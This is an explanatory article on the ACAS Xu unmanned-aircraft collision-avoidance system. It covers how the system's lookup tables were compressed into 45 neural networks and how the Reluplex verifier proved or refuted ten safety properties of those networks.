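# The ACAS Xu neural networks in verification research and the lookup tables in the standard

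## How ACAS Xu decides, and why its table is large

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic with the aircraft's sensors and, when a collision threatens, issues an instruction such as a left turn. It looks up these instructions in large numeric tables computed long before the flight. In 2016 researchers compressed an early version of the table for turns into a neural network. A later set of 45 small networks, trained on the early prototype table, became the most used test problem for neural network verifiers, programs that prove what a network can and cannot output. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the performance standard for ACAS Xu in December 2020, and it kept lookup tables.

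### From hand-written rules to a decision process

An onboard collision-avoidance system is a last resort for when other protections have failed and less than a minute remains to avoid a collision. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes those other protections: airways at separate altitudes, and air traffic controllers who normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart laterally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder. The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Designers also try to keep alerts rare, because needless ones disrupt traffic and teach pilots to distrust the system.

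Large airliners worldwide carry TCAS II, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Once a second it interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and extends their flight paths and its own in straight lines. It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the intruder by the closing speed. If that time and the projected vertical separation both fall below set thresholds, the intruder counts as a threat. TCAS II then projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g to 1,500 ft per minute. It generally picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest vertical rate that still achieves the required minimum separation. It never advises a turn, because it measures the intruder's bearing too coarsely to determine whether left or right is safer.

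TCAS adds many rules to this core to compensate for sensor error and for pilots who do not respond as the projection assumes. Some are heuristic rules "whose justification has been lost", according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010). The rules were also hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. The paper also cites American data in which more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations.

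The US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, in 2009. Its developers do not write the rules. They write down a model of how encounters unfold and a list of costs, and a computer derives the best instruction for every situation. The model is a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states, each describing one possible arrangement of the two aircraft;
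- a set of actions, here the advisories that the system can issue;
- for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state;
- a cost for each undesirable event.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Anything from the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state, which is why ACAS Xu's variables include the previous advisory.

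The designers set the costs to reflect their priorities. In *ACAS X*, Rosenkrans (2014) reports an example from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, in which an alert might have a weight of 0.01 if an NMAC has a weight of 1. Changing the ratio changes how the whole system behaves. In the first of nine rounds of tuning for the airliner version, Holland and colleagues found an encounter in which the logic reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds. They raised the cost of a reversal and gave any second reversal an infinite cost.

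The computer solves the model by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of possible collision. For a state *s* and an action *a*, it calculates the expected cost

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and the minimum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose, with invented figures, that one second before closest approach the chance of an NMAC is 30% without an alert and 5% with a climb. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.30. Climbing costs 0.05 plus 0.01 for the alert, or 0.06. The computer records both numbers, takes 0.06 as the value of that state, and uses it to evaluate the states one second earlier. The procedure covers every possible trajectory without listing any of them. For the vertical logic it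 took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, according to Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

Holland and colleagues, who worked on ACAS X, estimated from simulations that an aircraft with TCAS had 3.60% of the NMACs it would have had with no system, compared with 1.48% for ACAS X. But the solution is optimal only with respect to the model. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, a procedure the model left out.

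ACAS X has since become a family of systems. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, lists Xa for commercial planes, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. Xa advises only climbs and descents, as TCAS II does. Xu can also advise turns, and the neural networks come from this horizontal part of its logic.

### The state and the advisories

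Seven variables define an encounter in the horizontal logic.

| Symbol | Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | range | distance from ownship to intruder |
| θ | bearing | angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| ψ | relative heading | the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's heading |
| v_own | ownship speed | |
| v_int | intruder speed | |
| τ | time to loss of vertical separation | seconds until the two aircraft are no longer safely apart in altitude |
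| a_prev | previous advisory | the instruction now in force |

The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above. The sixth, τ, accounts for altitude by measuring how long vertical distance will continue to protect the aircraft, with τ = 0 meaning that it no longer does. The seventh makes the system less likely to change its instruction every second.

ACAS Xu can issue five advisories. Clear of conflict means that no avoiding turn is necessary. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3 degrees per second.

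### One lookup

The table covers only a grid of selected values, so the aircraft's real state almost never matches a state in the table. Suppose the intruder is 8,200 ft away, 10 degrees to the right of the nose, and flying in the opposite direction at the same altitude, with no advisory in force. If the grid has points at 8,000 and 9,000 ft, the software rounds the distance to 8,000 ft, and it rounds the other variables in the same way. The table stores five scores for the resulting grid point, one for each advisory, and the software issues the advisory with the best score.

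The best score is either the highest or the lowest, depending on the sign convention. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, reports the 2016 experiment and uses formulas in which the highest score is best. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), describes the stored numbers as expected costs, so the lowest is best. The lowest score is also best in the 45 benchmark networks.

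A single lookup would be enough if the sensors were perfect. Since they are not, ACAS Xu uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, to produce several possible states with a weight for each. It looks up all of them and chooses the advisory with the best weighted total. In terms of costs:

a* = arg min Σ b(s_i) · Q(s_i, a)

Here s_i is one of the sampled states, b(s_i) is its weight, and "arg min" selects the advisory a with the smallest sum. The invented figures below show the effect. State A is the encounter just described, with a weight of 0.7. In state B, with a weight of 0.3, the intruder's slightly different heading takes it across the ownship's path.

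| Advisory | Cost in A | Cost in B | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.215 |
| Weak left | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.087 |
| Strong left | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| Weak right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.290 |
| Strong right | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.340 |

Clear of conflict is the best advisory in state A, and strong left is the best in state B. The system issues weak left, which is the best in neither, because its penalty is small in either state. A table that stored only the best advisory for each state could not produce this result.

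When there are several intruders, the software can look up the scores for each one separately and then either add them or consider only the worst case. It also adjusts some scores during the flight. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes one adjustment that makes the system less likely to end a strong turn too early. Any replacement for the table in the same system therefore has to reproduce the scores themselves reasonably well, not only their order.

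### Why the table is large

Each variable added to the state multiplies the number of grid points by the number of values it can take. The vertical logic of ACAS Xa uses five variables, and its table has 4.5 million states, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu needs seven variables. In the later ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues studied, the grid has 41 values for range, 39 for each of the two angles, 12 for each of the two speeds and 10 for τ, which gives nearly 90 million states. The seventh variable is the previous advisory, and there is a separate table of that size for each of its five values. The grid is not especially fine, and doubling the number of values of the other six variables would make each table 64 times larger.

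The early prototype from 2016 used a different grid, but its table was also very large. Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. The developers cut this by a factor of 180 by removing states in regions where the scores change smoothly, which Julian and colleagues say had only a minor effect on the table's decisions. The remaining 120 million states have five scores each, so the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The compression experiments call this reduced version the "original table", so their measurements of how closely a network matches the table compare the network with an approximation of the full table.

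The two-gigabyte table is large for certified aircraft electronics, though not for a laptop. Modern hardware could hold it, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted something that would run on existing equipment. The 2018 paper by Julian and colleagues suggests that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

### Networks, proofs and the closed loop

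A neural network can save space by calculating the scores instead of storing them. It takes the state variables as inputs and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function. In the ACAS Xu networks this function is the ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer gives the five scores. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come close to those in the table.

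Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the 45 networks to verification research, use a tiny example with one input, two hidden units and one output. A network of this kind can calculate

y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

For x = 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so y = 3. For x = −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, so y = −3. The output always equals the input. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. Analysing the whole network is harder because n hidden units can have as many as 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, each with its own formula.

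Suppose that someone wants to know whether the output of this small network can fall below 1 when the input lies between 1 and 2. Testing the inputs 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on reveals no failure, but it leaves out every number in between. A proof covers them all: throughout that range the first unit is on and the second is off, so y = x, and y is at least 1. A neural network verifier carries out this kind of reasoning on larger networks. It receives a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and it returns either a proof that the output never occurs there or an input that produces it. (It may also run out of time.)

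The distinction matters more for a network than for a table. A program can check a table's entries one by one because there are finitely many, but a network accepts any real numbers as inputs, including those between the grid points on which it was trained. Katz and colleagues note that earlier checks of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argue that no number of simulations can rule out a fault in a continuous network.

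In this way, a verifier proves an open-loop property, a statement about a single evaluation of the network. One example from Katz and colleagues is that the network advises a strong right turn whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Closed-loop safety is the claim that an aircraft following one advisory after another never reaches an NMAC. It involves repeated evaluations because each advisory changes the aircraft's path, and the new positions and that advisory, now a_prev, become inputs to the next evaluation.

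An open-loop property can hold at every step while the aircraft still collides. For example, a property might require that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. A network that alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second satisfies this property, but the aircraft flies almost straight on. To exclude such cases, a proof has to include the motion of both aircraft and the time the ownship takes to respond. Katz and colleagues left that step to future work.

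## The 2016 experiment in compressing the table

Five engineers carried out the experiment: Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University, Jessica Lopez and Jeffrey Brush of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and Michael Owen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the work. ACAS Xu had already flown in 2014 on Ikhana, an unmanned NASA aircraft, but the size of its table remained a problem.

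In their 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues gave a target of 120 MB, which meant shrinking the 2.4 GB table by a factor of 20. Memory remains scarce in avionics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest variants of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

Engineers working on the airliner version had already found two ways to shrink its table. They could store a repeated block once, since many states had identical scores, and they could use two bytes per number instead of four without losing performance. This was enough for a table of climbs and descents, but the ACAS Xu table was much larger. In 2016 Julian and colleagues therefore tried searching for repetition inside the table and, separately, replacing the table with a neural network.

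### Folding the table

The team called the first method origami compression because it folds the table along its symmetries. It first splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories. Each contains the scores of the new advisory for every combination of range, the two angles, the two speeds and τ.

The method then removes an offset from each small table. For every combination of the first five variables, it finds the lowest score across all values of τ, subtracts it, and stores it separately. The remainders describe how the score varies with τ, and they are very similar across the 25 tables. Some are also mirror images, because a left turn away from an intruder on the right mirrors a right turn away from an intruder on the left. The method therefore also compares each remainder with reflected versions of the others, in which θ and ψ have the opposite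 sign.

To decide whether two remainders are similar enough to share storage, the method computes a distance between them:

d = σ / ((r₁ + r₂) / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the absolute differences between the entries of the two remainders, and r₁ and r₂ are the remainders' ranges (highest value minus lowest). If d is below a chosen tolerance, one remainder replaces both. To recover a score during flight, the software looks up the shared remainder and adds back the offset.

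The strictest tolerance left 15 distinct remainders and a total size of 812.6 MB. The loosest left a single remainder, shared by all 25 tables, and a total size of 172.7 MB. The published sizes match 45.7 MB for each distinct remainder plus a fixed amount of about 127 MB for the offsets. Because the offsets alone exceed the 120 MB target, no tolerance could have met it. The sizes are also consistent with two bytes per number, whereas the 2.4 GB figure assumes four, so part of the saving seems to come from coarser rounding rather than folding.

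Origami also introduces small errors wherever it merges remainders that are not identical. (In 2026 Boniol and colleagues compressed later ACAS Xu tables without any error by using decision diagrams.)

### A network in place of the table

The 2016 network has six hidden layers between its seven inputs and five scores, wide at first and narrower towards the end. The team chose the widths so that the network would have about 600,000 parameters (weights and constants), which occupy 2.4 MB at four bytes each. The table has 600 million scores, so the network is smaller by a factor of 1,000.

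Training went through the whole table 1,200 times and took four days on a machine with four graphics processors. Origami took 92 seconds on an ordinary computer.

The main difficulty was the loss function, the measure of error in the network's scores that training tries to reduce. The usual choice, squared error, penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. But in this table the best and second-best advisories often have nearly the same score, so a small error in the wrong direction reverses their order.

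In the invented figures below, the advisory with the lowest cost is best. Both estimates are off by 0.01 on each advisory's cost, so their squared errors are equal, but the second estimate changes the best advisory from clear of conflict to weak left.

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.05 | 0.06 | | |
| First estimate | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
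| Second estimate | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

The asymmetric loss in the last column multiplies the squared error by a penalty factor when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of any other. These are the errors that can reverse the order of the advisories. The example uses a factor of 8 for the best advisory and 2 for the others. Julian and colleagues used the same four-to-one ratio because every state has one best advisory and four others.

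Training the network only to name the best advisory, as in ordinary classification, would have avoided the problem, but ACAS Xu also needs the scores to weigh the several possible states consistent with its sensor readings. The asymmetric loss is a compromise between naming the best advisory and approximating the scores. In states where the table advises a turn, a network trained with ordinary squared error gave the same advisory 72–74% of the time, compared with 90–94% for one trained with the asymmetric loss.

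### Agreement with the table, and simulated flights

To compare the compressed versions with the table, the team first counted the grid points at which the best advisory had changed. They then ran each version in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, with varied geometries and sensor noise, and weighted each encounter by its likelihood.

| Version | Size | Best advisory changed | P(NMAC) | P(alert) | P(reversal) |
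|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2.4 GB | | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 | 0.0074 |
| Origami, 15 remainders | 812.6 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 | 0.0074 |
| Origami, 8 remainders | 492.6 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.556 | 0.0077 |
| Origami, 7 remainders | 446.9 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.653 | 0.0068 |
| Origami, 1 remainder | 172.7 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.626 | 0.0118 |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.531 | 0.0069 |

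The network disagreed with the table at 2.07% of all grid points, but in 6–10% of the states where the table advises a turn. The overall rate is lower because the table advises no turn in most states, and the network reproduces that advice more reliably.

It also covers only the best advisory. The order of the top two changed in 23.83% of states, and the order of all five in 37.94%. Julian and colleagues explain that training did little to preserve the order of the other advisories. Their order matters in flight because ACAS Xu sometimes issues an advisory that is second best in every state it treats as possible.

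In the simulations, however, the network did better than the table it was trained on. It had 18% fewer NMACs, 4% fewer alerts and 7% fewer reversals, in which the system changes the direction of its turn. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoothness. Their simulation read the table by rounding to the nearest grid point, so the table's advisories change in jumps, while the network computes a score for the exact state. In one encounter both versions advised a left turn, but the network did so earlier. The aircraft with the network passed in front of the intruder, while the aircraft with the table turned too late, tried to reverse and pass behind, and ended in an NMAC.

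If smoothness is the reason, interpolating between neighbouring grid points in the table might achieve the same result, since it also removes the jumps. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review that Kochenderfer co-wrote, describes ACAS X as interpolating in this way. The 2016 paper does not test the network against an interpolated table.

The origami version with seven remainders changed the best advisory almost three times as often as the network did, yet it had 16% fewer NMACs than the table because it alerted more. A low NMAC rate is therefore no evidence of a faithful copy. The paper also gives no margins of error. If all encounters had equal weight, the rates would correspond to roughly 232 NMACs for the table and 191 for the network. These are small numbers for a comparison, and unequal weights generally make such estimates less certain.

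Julian and colleagues noted that the encounter set concentrates on near misses, which is why the system alerts in more than half of the encounters. An earlier alert helps in a near miss but may be a nuisance in ordinary traffic. They wrote that only a broader set of encounters could show whether the network still alerts less often in such traffic. They also acknowledged "significant certification concerns" about neural networks, which they left for the future.

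### From one network to 45

The network saved memory, but each evaluation took 0.32 milliseconds on the machine used for training, about 100 times as long as a table lookup. A library for fast matrix arithmetic reduced this to 0.077 milliseconds. Origami slowed lookups by only about 30%.

An evaluation time of a third of a millisecond matters because ACAS Xu has to evaluate many states before it can issue one advisory. It may face up to 30 intruders, each with several possible states, and it also looks ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last. The 2018 paper by Julian and colleagues puts the total at hundreds of evaluations, which must all finish within one second on processors much slower than those in the laboratory. In that paper's measurements, the single network took 50 times as long as the table.

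They first tried pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights. They removed 2% at a time and retrained after each step. Other researchers had removed 90% of the connections from image-recognition networks without harm, but here both the score errors and the share of changed advisories had doubled once 60% were gone. At 80%, the advisories changed drastically. Storing a network with missing connections also takes extra work, so pruning could not have recovered a factor of 50.

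The team succeeded by splitting the network. They divided the training data by τ and previous advisory, then trained a separate small network on each part. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial, lists nine values of τ: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. With five previous advisories, that gives 45 networks. The software selects one network for the current situation and evaluates only that one.

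Since τ and the previous advisory now determine which network to use, each network needs only the other five variables as inputs. The benchmark networks have six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. *acasxu_tf_keras* (rnbguy, 2020), a conversion of the networks to another software format, lists the number of parameters in each layer.

| Part of the network | Weights | Constants | Parameters |
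|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs to first hidden layer | 5 × 50 = 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Five further hidden layers | 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 | 5 × 50 = 250 | 12,750 |
| Last hidden layer to 5 outputs | 50 × 5 = 250 | 5 | 255 |
| Total | 13,000 | 305 | 13,305 |

At four bytes per parameter, one network takes up about 53 kilobytes. All 45 together have 598,725 parameters and take up 2.4 MB, the same as the single large network, but each evaluation requires less computation because it uses only about one forty-fifth of the parameters. Training was also faster. Each small network took about two hours, so four processors could train all 45 in a day.

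One drawback of the split is that the small networks, unlike the large one, cannot learn from similarities between neighbouring values of τ. Another is that the set's output is smooth in only five of the seven variables. For example, there is no network for a τ of 30 seconds, so the software has to use the one for 20 or 40 seconds, and the advisory can jump when it switches between them.

The 45 networks were in use by February 2017, when Katz and colleagues proved properties of them with Reluplex. The networks described in the 2018 compression paper are slightly different, with 45 units per layer and about 11,000 parameters each. If that description is accurate, that paper's simulation results do not apply directly to the benchmark networks, although both sets came from the same method.

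### Two corrections, and a second simulation

Before testing the small networks, the team revised the table because it too often issued split advisories, in which the system declares the aircraft clear of conflict and then has to alert again. The new simulations used 10 million encounters and also measured how often split advisories occurred. In the first run, the small networks had 25% more NMACs than the revised table, and the team traced the poor results to two problems in training.

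One difficulty was a sudden jump in the scores. If an advisory is in force and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other by flying straight on, the table adds a penalty to clear of conflict so that the alert does not end too early. Most penalties spread gradually to neighbouring states during dynamic programming. This one does not, because once clear of conflict is chosen, it becomes the previous advisory at the next step and the penalty no longer applies. This leaves a band of penalized states with sharp edges. A ReLU network is a continuous function and reproduces such edges badly, and trying to fit them also made its scores less accurate elsewhere.

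The penalty depends only on a simple geometric condition, so the team removed it from the training data and had the software add it back afterwards. With the ownship at the origin and flying along the x-axis, the intruder is at

x = ρ cos θ, y = ρ sin θ

and moves relative to the ownship at

u = v_int cos ψ − v_own, w = v_int sin ψ

The time to closest approach is then

t = −(x·u + y·w) / (u² + w²)

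and the distance at that moment is √((x + t·u)² + (y + t·w)²). Take an intruder 8,200 ft away, 10 degrees to the right of the nose and flying in the opposite direction, and suppose that both aircraft fly at 500 ft per second. They are closest after about 8 seconds, at a distance of about 1,420 ft. This is less than 4,000 ft, so the penalty applies if an advisory is in force.

The other problem came from the asymmetric loss, which penalized only the errors that could reverse the order and so led the network to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the rest. As a result, the adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the costs during flight no longer had their intended effect. Suppose, again with invented costs, that a strong left turn is in force and the table gives 0.05 for clear of conflict and 0.09 for continuing the turn. An adjustment of 0.05 against ending the turn raises the first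 cost to 0.10, and the turn continues. If the network gives 0.03 and 0.11 instead, it also ranks clear of conflict first, but the same adjustment raises that cost only to 0.08, and the turn ends. The team solved this by adding the adjustments to the table's costs first, and using the advisory that was then best as the "best advisory" in the loss function.

| Version | P(NMAC) | P(alert) | P(reversal) | P(split) |
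|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.671 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| 45 networks, first training | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.567 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| After removing the penalty | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.610 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| After also including the adjustments | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.651 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

Each correction brought the networks closer to the table. The final set had 1.4% fewer NMACs and 17% fewer split advisories than the table, but 16% more reversals, which Julian and colleagues call a slight increase. It also ran about 3% faster. The 18% advantage in NMACs that the network had in 2016 had almost disappeared, although the two experiments are not strictly comparable because they used different tables and encounters. The later result supports the more modest conclusion that the networks perform about as well as the table in simulation while using a thousandth of the memory.

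Julian and colleagues published this work in the *Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics* in March 2019. They noted that neural networks had never been used in certified, safety-critical aircraft electronics, and suggested that Reluplex could be used to verify and certify them.

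## Reluplex and the first proofs about the networks

In 2017 five Stanford researchers introduced Reluplex, the verifier that produced the first proofs about the 45 networks. Two of the five, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped develop the networks. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, but before Reluplex, according to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

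### Why the problem is hard

Fixing which units are on and which are off turns a ReLU network into a linear formula. A computer can then quickly check whether any input in a region gives a forbidden output by solving a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

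A better method can skip most of the combinations, but probably no method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast way of finding solutions could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Their argument translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause has at least one true part. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

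1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses, the output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would also be a fast puzzle solver.

However, a network accepts any real number, so the proof has to exclude inputs such as 0.5. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added units that calculate max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, believing that only inputs close to 0 or 1 would pass. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange pointed out that x = 2ε also passes. So does x = 0.5, which breaks the translation. For example, the clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" cannot both be true. But with A = 0.5 each clause comes out as 1, so the output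 is 2, as if the puzzle had a solution.

Sälzer and Lange replaced the added units with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also found a gap in the other half of the proof, where Katz and colleagues had given no limit on the length of the input that serves as a solution. A solution is quick to check only if that input is not too long to write down. The extended version of the paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), supplies the limit. The theorem therefore stands, and the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

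The corrected proof also shows that the difficulty lies in working out which units are on. Once someone has guessed that, only a linear program remains to be solved. Reluplex saves time by guessing the states of as few units as it can.

### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and establishing that none exists. The method extends simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex".

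Each hidden unit becomes two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. Linear equations connect the f values of one layer to the b values of the next. Every variable can have a lower and an upper bound. The bounds on the inputs describe the region, and those on the outputs describe the forbidden result. The simplex algorithm can handle these equations and bounds, but not the condition f = max(0, b).

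Reluplex allows that condition to be false temporarily. It starts with every variable at zero and repairs one fault at a time. It first corrects variables that are out of bounds and equations that do not balance. It then looks for a pair in which f differs from max(0, b), and changes either f or b to remove the difference. Each repair can cause a new fault elsewhere, which Reluplex then repairs.

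Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on their small network with input x, two hidden units and output y. Its equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Because this version adds the two units, its output is the absolute value of x. The paper states that the output is always x, which is the same for positive inputs but not for negative ones.

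| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

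The search ends with an input of 0.5 and an output of 0.5. To balance an equation, the program rewrites it so that the variable it is about to change stands alone on one side. For instance, it turns y = f₁ + f₂ into f₁ = y − f₂ before it raises f₁. This rewriting is called a pivot, and a search on a large network can require millions of them.

Repairs alone might continue forever, so Reluplex splits the problem in two once it has repaired the same pair five times, a limit chosen by trial and error. It then searches one part assuming the unit is on and the other assuming it is off. With a suitable rule for choosing pivots, splitting guarantees that the search ends.

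Many units never need a split, because their bounds already determine their state. For example, if the input of the small network lies between 1 and 2, b₁ is at least 1, so the first unit must be on and f₁ is at least 1. Since f₂ cannot be negative, y is at least 1, and the program can prove this without splitting.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough for the bounds to determine the rest. The program can also undo several splits at once when it finds a contradiction. For example, if it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three together.

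To see whether a special program was necessary, the team also tried five general ones. CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat are SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. Gurobi solves linear programs, including ones with on/off variables. Each program had four hours per question to answer eight simple questions about two of the networks, such as whether a particular score could reach a given value. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Yices and MathSat answered two each, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. Gurobi answered three, in one second each, without splitting into cases, but ran out of time on the five that required splitting. The correct answer to all eight questions was yes, so the comparison measured how quickly the programs find an input, not how quickly they prove that none exists.

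### Ten properties and their results

The main experiment tested ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀. Katz and colleagues chose them to check that the networks do not order unnecessary turns, give consistent advice within a region, and do not order strong turns when vertical separation will last a long time. Three of them follow, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. Angles run counterclockwise, so a positive bearing is to the left, and the lowest score is best.

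- **φ₁:** if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score of clear of conflict is at most 1500.
- **φ₃:** if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then clear of conflict does not have the lowest score.
- **φ₈:** if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds are between 600 and 1200, then either weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest score.

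The table gives all ten results. Each of φ₅ to φ₁₀ concerns one network, which the table identifies by its previous advisory and value of τ.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict scores at most 1500 | All 45 | Proved on 41, timeout on 4 | 394,517 |
| φ₂ | Same as φ₁ | Clear of conflict is not the worst | 36 with a turn in force | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 82,882 |
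| φ₃ | Intruder close ahead, approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on 42 | 28,156 |
| φ₄ | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved on 42 | 12,475 |
| φ₅ | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Clear of conflict, 0 s | Proved | 19,355 |
| φ₆ | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict, 0 s | Proved | 180,288 |
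| φ₇ | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Clear of conflict, 100 s | Timeout | |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation, intruder behind | Weak left or clear of conflict | Weak left, 100 s | Violated | 40,102 |
| φ₉ | Intruder nearby | Strong left | Weak right, 5 s | Proved | 99,634 |
| φ₁₀ | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Strong left, 20 s | Proved | 19,944 |

Altogether, Reluplex reported 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. The 41 proofs of φ₁ took about four and a half days of computing and more than 1.5 million splits. The 42 proofs of φ₃ took less than eight hours and about 52,000 splits, or about 1,240 per network. Both split totals are far below 2³⁰⁰.

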